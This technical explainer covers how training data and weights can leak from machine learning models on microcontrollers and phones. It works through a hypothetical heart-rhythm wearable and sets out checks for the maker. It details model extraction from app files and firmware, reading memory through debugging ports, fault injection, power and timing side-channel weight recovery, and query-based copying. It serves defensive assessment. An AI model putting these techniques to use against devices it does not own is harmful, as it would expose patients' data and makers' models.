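# Training-data and weight leakage from machine learning models on small devices

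## Small models on devices and what can leak from them

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a set of example records. Cloud services keep their models on company servers, but many models now run on the device that collects the data, such as a watch, doorbell camera or phone. The weights are then stored on hardware the company does not own. If the training records came from patients or customers, the weights may contain some information about them, and someone who has the device may be able to recover part of it. Leakage means the loss of this information or of the weights themselves, which are often a company's main asset.

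### The devices

An edge device is any device that runs a model where the data arises. The smallest are microcontrollers, single chips that combine a processor, a little working memory and some flash, the storage that keeps its contents without power. Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TinyML Security*, a survey of threats to models on such chips, compare three microcontroller boards with a larger board and a phone:

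| Device | Kind | Working memory | Storage | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO-F746NG | microcontroller | 340 kB | 1 MB | 216 MHz |
| NUCLEO-L4R5ZI | microcontroller | 640 kB | 2 MB | 120 MHz |
| CY8CPROTO-062-4343W | microcontroller | 1 MB | 2 MB | 150 MHz |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | edge board | 8 GB | up to 2 TB | 2.4 GHz |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 | phone | 8 GB | 512 GB | 3.2 GHz |

The microcontrollers run 15 to 27 times slower than the phone, but they have 8,000 to 24,000 times less working memory, so memory is the main limit on which model fits. Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025) report in *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* that classical models for microcontrollers take up less than 250 kB and compressed deep networks a few hundred kilobytes. Even a network that spots spoken keywords is a tight fit, since it needs 687 kB of flash and 216 kB of working memory, according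 to Huckelberry and colleagues. Phones have far more room. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a systematic review of attacks and defences by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), gives a size of about 40 MB for the smallest version of the speech transcriber Whisper. An edge board can run anything from a simple classifier to a large deep network.

Phones and microcontrollers differ in software as well as hardware. A phone's operating system separates apps from one another and stores a model as a file. A microcontroller often has no full operating system, and its program and model form one block of bytes, called the firmware image.

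### From training to flash memory

All the worked calculations use one invented product, a wearable that classifies heart rhythms. Its model takes 256 successive readings of the heart's electrical signal, passes them through layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, and scores each of 10 rhythm classes. The maker trained it on 2,000 records, one per patient. The dimensions come from a real experiment in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, where Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) trained a network of exactly this shape on 2,000 small images and ran it on two microcontrollers.

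Every unit in a layer has one weight for each value that enters it, so the count is a sum of products:

A fully connected network with 256 inputs and layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units has 256 × 128 + 128 × 64 + 64 × 32 + 32 × 10 = 32,768 + 8,192 + 2,048 + 320 = 43,328 weights.

Training normally uses 32-bit numbers, four bytes each, which makes 173,312 bytes. With one byte per weight the total falls to 43,328 bytes, roughly 43 kB. (Many networks also add a constant, the bias, at each unit. Here that would mean 234 more numbers and less than 1 kB.)

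The step from four bytes to one is quantisation. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which covers the company's software for running models on devices, defines the relation between a stored integer and the number it stands for:

real value = (stored integer − zero point) × scale.

For weights, the zero point is 0 and the integer runs from −127 to 127. To quantise a layer, one can take the largest absolute value among its weights, divide it by 127 to get the scale, then divide every weight by the scale and round to the nearest integer. If the largest absolute value is 0.635, the scale is 0.635 / 127 = 0.005. A weight of 0.2137 becomes 0.2137 / 0.005 = 42.74, which rounds to 43, and the device stores the byte 00101011. When the model runs, that byte stands for 43 × 0.005 = 0.215. The error is 0.0013, and with this scale no weight can be off by more than 0.0025.

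Pruning and distillation are two other common ways to shrink a model. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, usually with some retraining to recover accuracy. If the maker pruned half of the example classifier's weights and stored the rest in the same grid, the model would still fill 43,328 bytes because each zero would take up a byte. Huckelberry and colleagues note that pruning in the most used microcontroller toolkit helps a file compress but does not reduce its footprint in memory. Distillation starts from a larger model, the teacher. The maker runs the teacher on a set of inputs, records the scores it gives to every class, and trains a small model to reproduce those scores. The small model may never be trained on the records used to train the teacher.

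*Build and convert models*, a guide to TensorFlow, Google's open machine learning library, describes how to put a finished model on the chip. A converter writes the trained model as a compact file. Because many microcontrollers have no file system, a one-line command then turns the file into an array of bytes in the C programming language, which the compiler builds into the program. In a worked example from Intel's *AN 1011* (2025), a small image classifier becomes an array of 660,296 bytes. Warden (2020), in *Converting a TensorFlow Lite .cc data array into a file on disk*, published a short script that reverses the array conversion, turning the array back into an ordinary model file for use in other tools.

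One of the chips that Sanjaya and Mishra used, an STM32F3, has 256 kB of flash and 40 kB of working memory. The example classifier's weights would not all fit in working memory, so they stay in flash, and the processor fetches them from there for each prediction. Anyone who can read the flash can therefore copy the whole model.

### What can leak

Leakage refers to several different losses, and one can occur without the others. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines most of them in its guide to attacks on machine learning.

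Membership inference establishes whether a given record was in the training set. Suppose an insurer already holds a customer's heart trace and learns only that it was one of the 2,000 training records. If all of those records came from a clinic for inherited heart disease, the insurer knows that the customer was a patient there. NIST gives a similar example of a medical study of people with a rare disease, and *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026) extends the point to smart electricity meters.

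Attribute inference fills in a missing fact about a person from the parts the attacker already knows. Somebody might have a patient's trace from a fitness app and want the diagnosis that the clinic attached to it. This one is easy to overcount. The classifier names a rhythm for any trace, including those of people who were never near the training set, because that is its job. The training record has leaked only if the model gives the diagnosis away more reliably for a patient in the training set than for a stranger with a similar trace. (A related attack, property inference, targets the group: what share of the 2,000 had a pacemaker, for instance.)

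Reconstruction recovers the content of a record from the model, here the 256 readings of one patient. Model inversion, as NIST explains, instead produces a representative of a class. A typical trace for an irregular heartbeat may look convincing without matching any real patient's record. The literature is harder to follow because the abbreviation MIA means model inversion in the survey by Huckelberry and colleagues and membership inference almost everywhere else.

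A functional copy is a model that behaves like the original but has different weights. A competitor could make one by feeding thousands of heart signals to the wearable, recording its outputs and training a new network on the pairs. An attacker who steals the exact weights has the same 43,328 bytes as the original. Both are forms of model extraction, and both directly harm the maker. Theft of the exact weights also matters to the patients, because it lets an attacker inspect every internal number on a fast computer, with no time limit. Researchers call this white-box access, as opposed to black-box access, where the attacker sees only outputs.

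### Wearers and patients

Running a model on the device protects the wearer's privacy by keeping their heartbeat data off the network. Makers of on-device products often point this out, and Somvanshi and colleagues list privacy among the main reasons to run models locally. But local processing doesn't protect the 2,000 patients whose data trained the model, because whatever the weights retain about them is already there when the device ships.

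Running the model locally can increase the privacy risk for the patients whose data trained it, because every customer who buys the wearable gets a copy of the weights. When the model runs on a server, the company's defences protect the weights and outsiders see only the model's answers. Sanjaya and Mishra understate the risk when they write that on-device inference "does not inherently guarantee privacy".

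### Who may attack

How much of this is possible depends on who is trying and what they can see.

- A buyer owns the device and has unlimited time with it. The buyer can choose inputs, watch outputs, open the case, try the debugging port and measure the chip's power use. Several units cost only several times the price, so it does not matter much if one breaks.
- A thief can do what a buyer can, usually with a single unit. A thief may also find the wearer's own recent data on it, which is a separate loss.
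- An app on the same phone normally has no view of another app's private files. With privileged access it can copy the whole model from storage, as Tsiatsikas and colleagues point out. Even an ordinary app can sometimes see side effects of the computation: Sanjaya and Mishra describe earlier work that inferred membership from the energy readings Android supplies to apps, although that attacker had also been able to slip crafted samples into the training data.
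- A supplier, such as the factory that programs the chips, may receive the firmware image as a plain file, before any protection on the device takes effect. A contractor that runs the training may see the records themselves.
- A remote user sees whatever outputs the product sends over a network, and with many microcontrollers that is very little. Updates are the exception. Huckelberry and colleagues describe an update system that sends new firmware unencrypted, so that an eavesdropper on the network could collect the weights without touching a device.

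The buyer deserves the most attention, because nobody can screen buyers and they can learn a lot without reading the flash. Sanjaya and Mishra fed candidate records to a chip, measured its power use during each prediction, and guessed from the measurements alone whether each record had been in the training set. They score the guesses on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the STM32F3, the attack scored 0.62 against a fully connected network that classified handwritten digits, which was right for 100% of training images and 92% of new ones. It scored 0.91 when the network classified photographs of objects and was right for 94% of training images but only 19% of new ones. The object classifier is too inaccurate to ship, so 0.62 is probably the better guide to a working product. To prepare the attack, the attacker also needs the candidate record with its correct class, the network's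 layout, a second chip of the same type and a supply of similar data.

### What the surveys cover, and the order of work

The literature on small devices is too thin to show how much models of this kind leak. Huckelberry and colleagues counted about 347 publications on tiny machine learning from 2015 to 2023, of which 9 dealt with security. They rate eleven attacks on a standard ten-point severity scale, but membership inference is not among them. Reading out the memory scores 4.6, and model extraction and model inversion score 4.2 each. All three are rated "medium", partly because the attacker must have the device in hand. That requirement gives the patients little protection, because every unit carries the same weights and one opened device exposes all 2,000 patients. Huckelberry and colleagues also acknowledge that the effect of extraction and inversion on tiny models is still poorly understood.

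Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched for work on every kind of edge device published between 2019 and 2025. They kept 61 studies according to their methods section, though their introduction gives 71. Seventeen of the 61 present attacks and 44 present defences. More of the defences protect the maker's intellectual property (27) than protect data (10), and only 2 concern microcontroller-class models. Only two of the attack studies target private data. One reconstructs inputs from the partly processed signals that a device passes to a server, and in the other a dishonest server spies on devices that train a model together. Neither targets the stored weights of a finished model.

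The gap is narrower than these counts suggest, because the searches only matched papers that mention on-device or mobile models. Once an attacker has copied the weights, the attack runs on an ordinary computer, and the much larger general literature on membership inference and reconstruction applies. The maker still has to measure leakage for a particular small model and its training set, because the general literature can't provide that figure.

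Measuring leakage works best in a fixed order. The maker first checks who can access the weights. If any buyer can read the flash, the maker should test with the full weights. If the flash is well locked, the maker can add weaker tests that use only the model's outputs. The next step is to estimate how much information about individuals the weights could store at most, which takes minutes and shows which leaks are worth worrying about. The maker then tests for membership and reconstruction. Protections, in training or on the chip, come after these tests because most of them reduce accuracy, use memory or cost money, and the results show where they are worthwhile. The maker should decide on release last, based on tests of the exact file that will ship, since quantisation, pruning and late retraining each produce a different set of weights.

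## Checking whether the weights can be read from files and firmware

The assessor first checks whether the weights can be copied out of a file, because an attacker who can do that needs no harder method. Unlike an outsider, the maker knows the weights and can search for them. For the example classifier, the maker picks 16 consecutive weights from the first layer and looks for those 16 bytes in the app, firmware image and update file that customers receive. Sixteen random bytes can take 2^128 values, and a 256 kB image has only about 2^18 starting positions, so a chance match is practically impossible. Weights cluster around zero, and a pruned model has long runs of zeros, so the maker should pick a stretch with varied values. If the bytes turn up, everyone who has the file has the weights. If they don't, the model may be encrypted, compressed or stored in a different order, and the assessor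 has to find out which.

### Model files in phone apps

Anyone can download an Android app and unpack it, and the model inside is often an ordinary file with a recognisable ending such as .tflite. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021) analysed 46,753 popular apps from US and Chinese app markets and found 1,468 that used on-device machine learning. Of those, 41% did not protect their models. The researchers still extracted models from 66% of the protected apps by fairly simple analysis of the running app. Most of the extracted models were commercial products, for tasks such as face recognition and reading bank cards.

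Later counts are not much better than those older figures. For *SoK*, a review that also tested published attacks, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected about 210,000 Android app packages dating from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were distinct. About 49% of all the models were unencrypted, but only 34% of the distinct ones were. The shares differ because each distinct unencrypted model appeared in about eight packages on average, compared with about four for the others. A model that a company trains on its own patients is unlikely to appear in other companies' apps, so 34% is probably the better estimate of how often such models are unencrypted.

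In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) built a tool that finds the functions an Android app uses to call its model, then calls them with the researchers' own inputs. They tested it on 1,511 apps, all among the most installed as of September 2021, and it worked on 1,250 (82.73%). The tool runs the model through the app without copying the weights, which gives an attacker unlimited black-box access. It worked for 68% of the apps with readable models, 45% of those with encrypted models and 92% of those with custom file formats. A custom format gives no protection against this attack because the app's own code reads the file. One of the failures that Ren and colleagues examined by hand was an app that needed electrocardiograms, which they could not supply but which an attacker interested in the example classifier would have.

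To separate encrypted models from readable ones, Ren and colleagues used entropy, a measure of how evenly a file uses the possible byte values:

H = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b),

where p(b) is the share of bytes with value b and the sum runs over all 256 values. The maximum is 8 bits per byte, and they counted a model as encrypted above 7.99. If the example classifier's weights follow a bell curve and the largest lies four standard deviations from zero, their entropy is about 7.0, well below the threshold. High entropy does not prove encryption, though, since good compression also pushes it towards 8. Very small files cause the opposite mistake. In a properly encrypted file of N bytes, chance variation alone lowers the measured entropy by about 184/N bits, so a file under roughly 18,000 bytes will usually miss 7.99 and look unencrypted. The example classifier, at 43,328 bytes, is large enough for the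 test to work.

iPhone apps are harder to study. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, found 1,883 models in 334 of the 2,907 apps they had collected by September 2022. Many of these apps use Core ML, Apple's framework for running models on its devices. Core ML is not open source and does not share trained weights with outsiders, and Hu and colleagues note that many people therefore took iPhone models to be safer than Android ones.

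In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 Core ML files and bundles from Apple's own system software and found readable weights in 368 of them, or 32%. They did not need a phone to get 644 of the 1,137 items, which came from system images that anyone can download. They also converted 155 compiled models, whose format Apple does not document, into files that Apple's public tools can load and run. One of the recovered models detects Siri's wake word. Apple ships it with 8-bit compression, and the researchers recovered its exact layers and quantisation scheme.

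The 32% figure may be too low or too high. The scan sampled only a small part of each file, so it could have missed readable weights, but 43 of the 281 blocks it counted as readable passed only because every sampled value was the same. The study shows that an undocumented format is poor protection, but it covers only Apple's models, not those in other developers' apps, and it did not examine Apple Watch software.

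### Encrypted models

Encryption protects a model file in storage, but the processor needs the decrypted weights to run the network. Some encryption methods allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but Nayan and colleagues consider them far from practical for real applications. The app therefore decrypts the model into working memory before making a prediction, and someone with full control of the phone can look for it there unless the model runs in isolated hardware. In Nayan and colleagues' test, decrypting a 1 MB model took only 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone.

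The protection encryption gives depends heavily on where the key is kept. Nayan and colleagues point out that some Android apps ship the key in the same package as the model, which lets an attacker decrypt the file directly. Apple's optional encryption for Core ML protects the key better. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) describes how Apple's developer software encrypts the compiled model with AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key, and uploads the key to Apple's server. The app fetches the key when it first starts, and a heavily disguised system component handles both the key and the decryption. Pastuszak, a security consultant, could not extract the key, and the weights stayed secret in that test. However, by attaching a debugger to the running app, Pastuszak could still run the encrypted model on chosen inputs and read its predictions.

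The evidence on copying decrypted weights from memory is mixed. Sun and colleagues built an extraction tool that recovered models even under three layers of encryption. Nayan and colleagues later tried the same tool on 10 randomly chosen encrypted models and recovered no complete model. Some apps would not start the model without a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account. Others blocked the tool, and it was hard to tell where a model began and ended in memory. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on phone models, likewise concludes that custom encryption and unusual frameworks make theft far from trivial.

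The account requirements would stop a researcher testing ten unrelated apps, but would hardly stop a competitor who wants one particular model. The technical obstacles are more serious, though they depend on the attacker's tools and may not last. The maker can test its own app without most of these difficulties. It can run the app on a phone it controls and search the memory for the same 16 bytes, so it does not need to know where the model starts.

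### Update files, ports and flash chips

For a microcontroller product, the update file may be the easiest thing to obtain. An attacker may be able to download an unencrypted update from the maker's website or intercept one in transit. A digital signature lets the device check that an update came from the maker, but it doesn't stop anyone from reading the file.

Without an update file, the attacker has to read the image from a device. Engineers program and test chips through debugging ports, and some products ship with these ports still open. Huckelberry and colleagues explain that a suitable hardware programmer can copy the entire memory through a port that uses either of the two common standards, JTAG and SWD. A simpler serial port, called UART, often gives a command prompt on the device. Other products keep their firmware on a separate flash chip, which an attacker can try to read directly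 even if the processor locks its own memory. Huckelberry and colleagues say that an SD card reader makes this easy for eMMC, a common type of storage chip.

These weaknesses have turned up in products from large companies. Huckelberry and colleagues cite work by Vasile and colleagues, who used debugging ports and direct reads of the flash to extract memory from three Amazon products and from devices made by Google, LG, Samsung and Asus. Any model stored in that memory would have been copied too. Huckelberry and colleagues rate the difficulty of such an attack as low.

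Readout protection blocks attempts to read the weights through the debugging port. On chips from STMicroelectronics, the maker of the STM32F3, the highest level prevents the port from accessing the flash, the working memory and the protection setting, while still allowing firmware updates. Lower levels block less, so the assessor should record the level used. This should be done on finished units, because someone may have skipped the setting on the production line. Physically removing the port is a poor substitute, because a skilled attacker can restore the connection.

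The same manufacturer also offers execute-only memory, which the processor may fetch as instructions but not read as data. This suits secret code but not an ordinary array of weights, because the program has to read the weights as data to multiply by them. A maker who turns this feature on may therefore have protected the program but left the model as exposed as before.

Protection can fail even when it is switched on. In fault injection, an attacker disturbs a chip at a chosen moment to make it skip or corrupt an instruction. Huckelberry and colleagues report that researchers have used this to bypass secure boot, the start-up check that allows only the maker's signed firmware to run. Secure boot and readout protection are separate mechanisms, so we can't infer from this how often fault injection would defeat readout protection. But an attacker who gets their own program running on the chip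 may be able to use that program to read the flash from inside.

The equipment needed for a fault attack depends on the method. An attacker can disturb the chip's clock or power supply with another microcontroller or a programmable logic chip. Optical attacks usually need a laser, and electromagnetic ones need a pulse generator. Huckelberry and colleagues describe fault attacks in general as costly, likely to break the device, and dependent on detailed knowledge of the chip and nation-state-level tools. That seems too strong for attacks on the clock or power supply, given the parts they list for these, and a buyer can replace a broken unit. Readout protection keeps out casual attackers, but it isn't a good enough reason to skip tests that assume the weights are known.

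### Networks compiled into code

An attacker who has the firmware image must still find the network in it. Many products use an interpreter, a general program that works through a stored model file. TensorFlow Lite Micro works this way, and *Efficient Neural Networks for Tiny Machine Learning* (2023) calls it the most popular choice for microcontrollers. The file sits in the image as one block, and *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that large blocks of weights should be easy to spot because firmware tends to be small. Other tools turn the model into program code. *EdgeMark* (2025) explains that the same LiteRT file can be either interpreted or converted to code. A product that uses compiled code has no separate model file, only machine instructions and arrays of numbers.

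Decompilers work backwards from such a program to the network. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) decompiles the output of two compilers, TVM and GLOW. It first splits the program into functions, each of which performs one network operation or several merged ones. Functions made by TVM check the sizes of the arrays they receive, so the tool can read those sizes from the code. In the example classifier, a function that turns 256 numbers into 128 would be the first layer and would need 256 × 128 = 32,768 weights. Where the sizes fit more than one operation, a language model identifies the right one from the decompiled code. The tool then runs the program and monitors its memory to determine how the functions connect and which weights each one uses. Any input in the right format works, because every input passes through the whole network.

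Compilers often rearrange weights in memory to make the program faster, which is one reason a search for 16 known bytes can miss them. The decompiler works out the arrangement from the array sizes and restores the original order.

Li and colleagues tested 88 programs without quantisation and recovered nearly identical networks. After they corrected the errors, every recovered model reached 100% inference accuracy. The 8 quantised programs were harder to recover because the tool has to convert stored integers back into ordinary numbers, using a small amount of training data to learn suitable weights. The models recovered from these programs are closer to functional copies than to the original weights, and on average they put the expected class first 72% of the time and among the first five 86% of the time.

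Most microcontroller models are quantised, so compiling one makes an exact copy harder to get with this tool. This protection is weak. None of the five earlier decompilers that Li and colleagues compared could handle quantised programs at all, so the tools are improving. The program also still contains the integer weights, and Agyemang and colleagues note that 8-bit weights are as easy to interpret as 32-bit ones once someone has found them.

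A model copied from a phone may also be limited to making predictions. Some white-box attacks need gradients, which measure how the model's error changes when its inputs or weights change, and on-device formats usually don't support computing them. Huang and colleagues describe a tool, REOM, that converts such models back into a form that does. An assessor should therefore not count a prediction-only format as protection.

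### The checks

The assessor should run these checks on finished units and on the files that customers actually receive.

| Check | What a failed check looks like |
|---|---|
| Search the app, firmware image and update file for a run of known weights | The bytes appear |
| Open every model file with standard tools | The model loads, or its layers are visible |
| Measure the entropy of the stored model | The value is clearly below 8 bits per byte |
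| Look for keys in the app package | A key that decrypts the model ships with it |
| Run the app on a phone the assessor controls and search its memory | The known weights appear after the model loads |
| Call the running app's prediction function with new inputs | It returns scores without any limit, which gives black-box access but not the weights |
| Connect to the debugging ports of a finished unit | A command prompt appears, or the memory can be copied |
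| Read any separate flash chip | The firmware is readable |
| Read the protection setting on several finished units | Protection is off, or below the highest level, on any unit |
| Decompile a program that contains a compiled network | The layer sizes match, and the recovered model gives the same outputs |

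## Checking whether the weights can be recovered by measurement or by queries

If no file contains readable weights and readout protection blocks the debugging port, a buyer can still measure the chip while it computes, or feed it inputs and record its answers. The assessor has to judge both routes, because measurement can recover the stored weights themselves, while queries usually produce a model that behaves like the original.

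### How a power measurement reveals a weight

A chip's power use depends slightly on the numbers it handles. Sending a value from memory to the processor takes more power if more of its bits are 1, and overwriting a register, a small storage slot inside the processor, takes more power if more bits flip. Correlation power analysis uses these differences to test guesses about a weight. The attacker runs the model on many known inputs and records the power use each time as a trace. For every value the weight could have, the attacker works out what the chip would have computed from each input and counts the bits that would be 1 or would flip. The best guess is the value whose counts correlate most strongly with the measured power.

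Suppose one weight of the example classifier is 43, and the attacker feeds in the values 3, 10 and 25. The products are 129, 430 and 1,075, which have 2, 6 and 5 bits set. A wrong guess of 42 would give 126, 420 and 1,050, which have 6, 4 and 4 bits set. If the power is low for the first input and higher for the other two, 43 fits and 42 does not. Real traces contain noise from everything else on the chip, so the attacker needs hundreds of them, and sometimes millions. A guess of 86 would fit as well as 43, because doubling a number shifts its bits without changing how many are set. To separate the two, the attacker examines the next step, when the chip adds another product to the running sum.

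The attacker recovers the weights in the sum one at a time. After finishing a layer, the attacker can calculate the inputs to the next one and repeat the process. For the example classifier, this means 255 guesses for each of 43,328 weights, or about 11 million in all, but the attacker can reuse the same traces for every weight. A mistake in an early weight makes the guesses that depend on it unreliable.

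### From microcontrollers to graphics chips

In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues applied the method to networks on two microcontrollers. They opened the package of an 8-bit chip, held an electromagnetic probe over it and recovered weights to within about 0.01 from 1,000 traces. The field near a chip varies with its power use, so a probe can replace a power meter. They did not need to know the network's layout, because they could count the units by eye in the recording and identify the function each unit applies to its sum from how long it took. A ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, took about 6 microseconds, and a sigmoid took about 189. They assumed that the inputs were known and that the program did not randomise its values (masking) or the order of its operations (shuffling). The networks were tiny, one with three hidden layers of 6, 5 and 5 units.

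Later attackers usually assumed that they already knew the network's layout. The survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) records this assumption for several of them. It is often reasonable, since many products use published designs.

Graphics chips are harder targets because they run many operations at once, which adds noise. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, attacked two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. They recovered weights from the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image classifier. They knew the model's layout, had an identical board to practise on, and removed the heat sinks to get closer to the chip. On the older board, which ran 16-bit weights, each weight they tried needed at most 20 million traces. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), another survey, reports that collecting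 about 15 million traces took 10 days. Each weight then took six minutes of computing. On the newer board, with 8-bit weights, collection took one day, but the attacker had to choose the inputs.

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered only a model's layout from Google's Edge TPU, a chip built to run neural networks. Working one layer at a time, they ran candidate layers on the chip and kept those whose electromagnetic traces matched the target's. They identified the layers' type, size and settings with 99.91% accuracy. The attacker must be able to load models onto the device and set the target's weights to zero. Someone who can edit the stored model can probably read it too, so the attack poses little extra threat to a product with locked memory. Kurian and colleagues also list the weight recovery by Batina and colleagues as unsuccessful on 32-bit chips, although the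 2018 paper reports recovering a weight of 2.453 on one, with twice as many measurements.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) returned to the newer Jetson board and recovered all 288 eight-bit weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They predicted the combined power of all the parallel computations that use the same weight at the same moment. This reduced the number of traces needed from millions to an average of 100,000 or 300,000 (the paper gives both figures). For one weight, combining measurements from several moments in each prediction reduced the number to about 10,000. They also set three of every four inputs to zero so that each result depended on a single weight.

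Much of this gain comes from convolution, which applies the same weights at many positions in an image. The example classifier is fully connected and uses each weight only once per prediction, so an attacker has fewer chances to recover it from each trace.

### Whole networks

These experiments recovered tiny networks or the first layers of larger ones. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (*ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, 2026) knew of no attack that had recovered every layer of a trained model of realistic depth from an edge device. They simulated such an attack to find out why. Their attacker sees the exact number of bits set or flipped, without noise. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are standard image classifiers.

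| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES key | treated as 1 | 16 key bytes | fewer than 10, for the exact key |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000, for a copy of equal accuracy |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000, for a copy of equal accuracy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | more than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so depth matters more than size for weight recovery. Exact recovery is harder still, since 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight of even the eight-layer network.

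Weights in deeper layers are harder to recover from power measurements, partly because a classifier reduces the variety in its data. A cipher scrambles its input, so its intermediate values vary widely, but a classifier discards detail because different photographs of a dog should all lead to the same answer. In the deep layers, the number that a weight multiplies may hardly change from one input to the next, so many guesses at the weight predict nearly the same power use. In VGG-11, 500 noise-free traces were enough for the second layer, but the third took 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. Photographs worked better than random numbers as inputs because they produced more variety in the deep layers.

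Rounding is the other cause. The simulated networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which lie further apart as they get larger. The gap is about 0.001 between 1 and 2, and about 0.008 between 8 and 16. If the running sum is 8 and the next product is 0.003, the chip rounds the result back to 8. A slightly different weight gives the same result, so an attacker who measures that sum can't tell the two weights apart. Qaiss and colleagues compared each correct weight with its nearest neighbour. The two gave the same product for about a quarter of inputs. After the addition, they gave the same result for about half of inputs at the second weight in a sum, and for nearly all inputs late in a long sum.

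Noise makes the attack far less accurate. Qaiss and colleagues set the noise to match the BarraCUDA measurements and attacked a trained EfficientNet with 12.24 million traces, which would take about eight days to measure at 17 a second. They recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly and 1.74% of the second's. The BarraCUDA experiment had used random weights instead of trained ones. When Qaiss and colleagues also used random weights, and gave the attacker the correct values of all earlier weights, the attack recovered 85.76% of the first layer's weights. The BarraCUDA experiment therefore makes stealing the weights of a real product look easier than it is.

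### Eight-bit code on a slow microcontroller

These results are less reassuring for the example classifier because Qaiss and colleagues left integer arithmetic to future work and took their noise level from a graphics chip.

The rounding problem largely disappears with 8-bit weights. The processor normally adds the products in a 32-bit register, which easily holds the largest possible sum in the first layer, 256 × 127 × 128 = 4,161,536. Changing a weight by one step changes the sum by exactly the input value, so two different guesses give different sums unless the input is zero. The program rounds only once per unit, when it converts the finished sum back to 8 bits. The attacker also has only 255 values to try for each weight, compared with about 35,000 in the 16-bit BarraCUDA attack.

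The loss of variety remains, but the network has only four layers of weights. The first layer holds 32,768 of the 43,328 weights, or 76%, and the attacker knows its inputs. If a unit in a later layer always outputs zero, the attacker can't recover the weights that multiply its output, but a copy works the same without them.

Noise is also lower on a simple chip that does one thing at a time. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) used an STM32F303, from the same family as the chip whose power Sanjaya and Mishra measured. They recovered one 32-bit weight exactly in 99% of trials with 171 traces. That figure makes the attack look easier than it is, because they first collected 50,000 practice traces on the same board and chose the first multiplication in a network of only 67 weights. Their recorder also captured only about 6,100 clock cycles at a time. At one multiplication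 per cycle, the example classifier would need eight recordings to cover a single prediction.

Timing can work where power analysis is difficult. *Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) describes an attack on a fitness tracker that classifies heart signals, which is close to the running example. On the three processors tested, a ReLU took a different number of clock cycles for positive sums than for negative ones. The attacker sets every input except one to zero, then raises that one until the timing changes. If the bias is 108 and the timing changes at an input of 36, the weight is −108/36 = −3.

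Maji and colleagues exactly recovered a two-layer digit classifier when it used integer arithmetic. They knew its layout, controlled every input and kept the rest of the chip inactive. Their worked example has 4-bit weights, and 8-bit weights would take more steps. For example, if the bias is 108 and the change appears at an input of 3, the weight could be anything from −36 to −53, so the attacker has to switch on other inputs to narrow the range. The buyer of a wearable would also have to set individual readings through the electrodes, and any filter between the electrodes and the model would blur them. The maker can check whether this attack applies by comparing how long the ReLU takes for positive and negative sums.

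None of these experiments recovered a trained 8-bit network as large as the example classifier. But the main obstacles in the simulations are weaker here, so the maker should not rely on them.

A maker can test its own chip more easily than an attacker can, because it can change the weights. In the leakage test that the BarraCUDA team used, the tester records one set of traces with a weight held fixed and another with that weight chosen at random each time, keeping everything else the same. For each moment in the trace, the tester calculates

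t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is the mean power, s the standard deviation and n the number of traces in each set. An absolute value above 4.5 marks a likely leak. The test found a leak from the first weight with 30,000 traces, far fewer than the attack itself needed. A leak doesn't prove that an attacker can recover the weight, and a clean result says little about someone who collects ten times as many traces. The maker can then run the guessing attack with all earlier weights filled in correctly and see how often the true value comes out on top. A real attacker using the same method and traces would do no better.

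An attacker might also recover weights by fault injection. Fillo and colleagues cite earlier work that used it to recover a network's last layer bit for bit. In principle, if a fault flips the sign of one product in that layer, the score of the class it contributes to changes by twice the product. An attacker who sees the exact score and knows the value entering the layer can then calculate the weight. However, the last layer holds only 320 of the example classifier's weights, and the values entering it depend on all the earlier layers.

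### Training a copy on the model's answers

An attacker who stops trying to recover the original weights can train a functional copy, usually over several rounds of queries. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that the answers from one round help the attacker choose more informative inputs for the next, which reduces the total number of queries.

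The attacker could query the example classifier by playing recorded heart signals into the wearable's electrodes. At one result every ten seconds, collecting 10,000 results would take about 28 hours. Querying a model in a phone app can be much faster, since the tool by Ren and colleagues calls the model directly.

The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on the model and on how closely the attacker's signals resemble real ones, so the maker should measure it. The maker can train copies on 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 of the model's answers and compare each copy with the original on fresh signals. A copy's fidelity is the share of these signals that it and the original assign to the same class. Fidelity can't be inferred from accuracy, because two models that are each right on 92% of signals may agree on as few as 84% if they make their mistakes on different ones. With 1,000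 fresh signals and a fidelity of 95%, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points.

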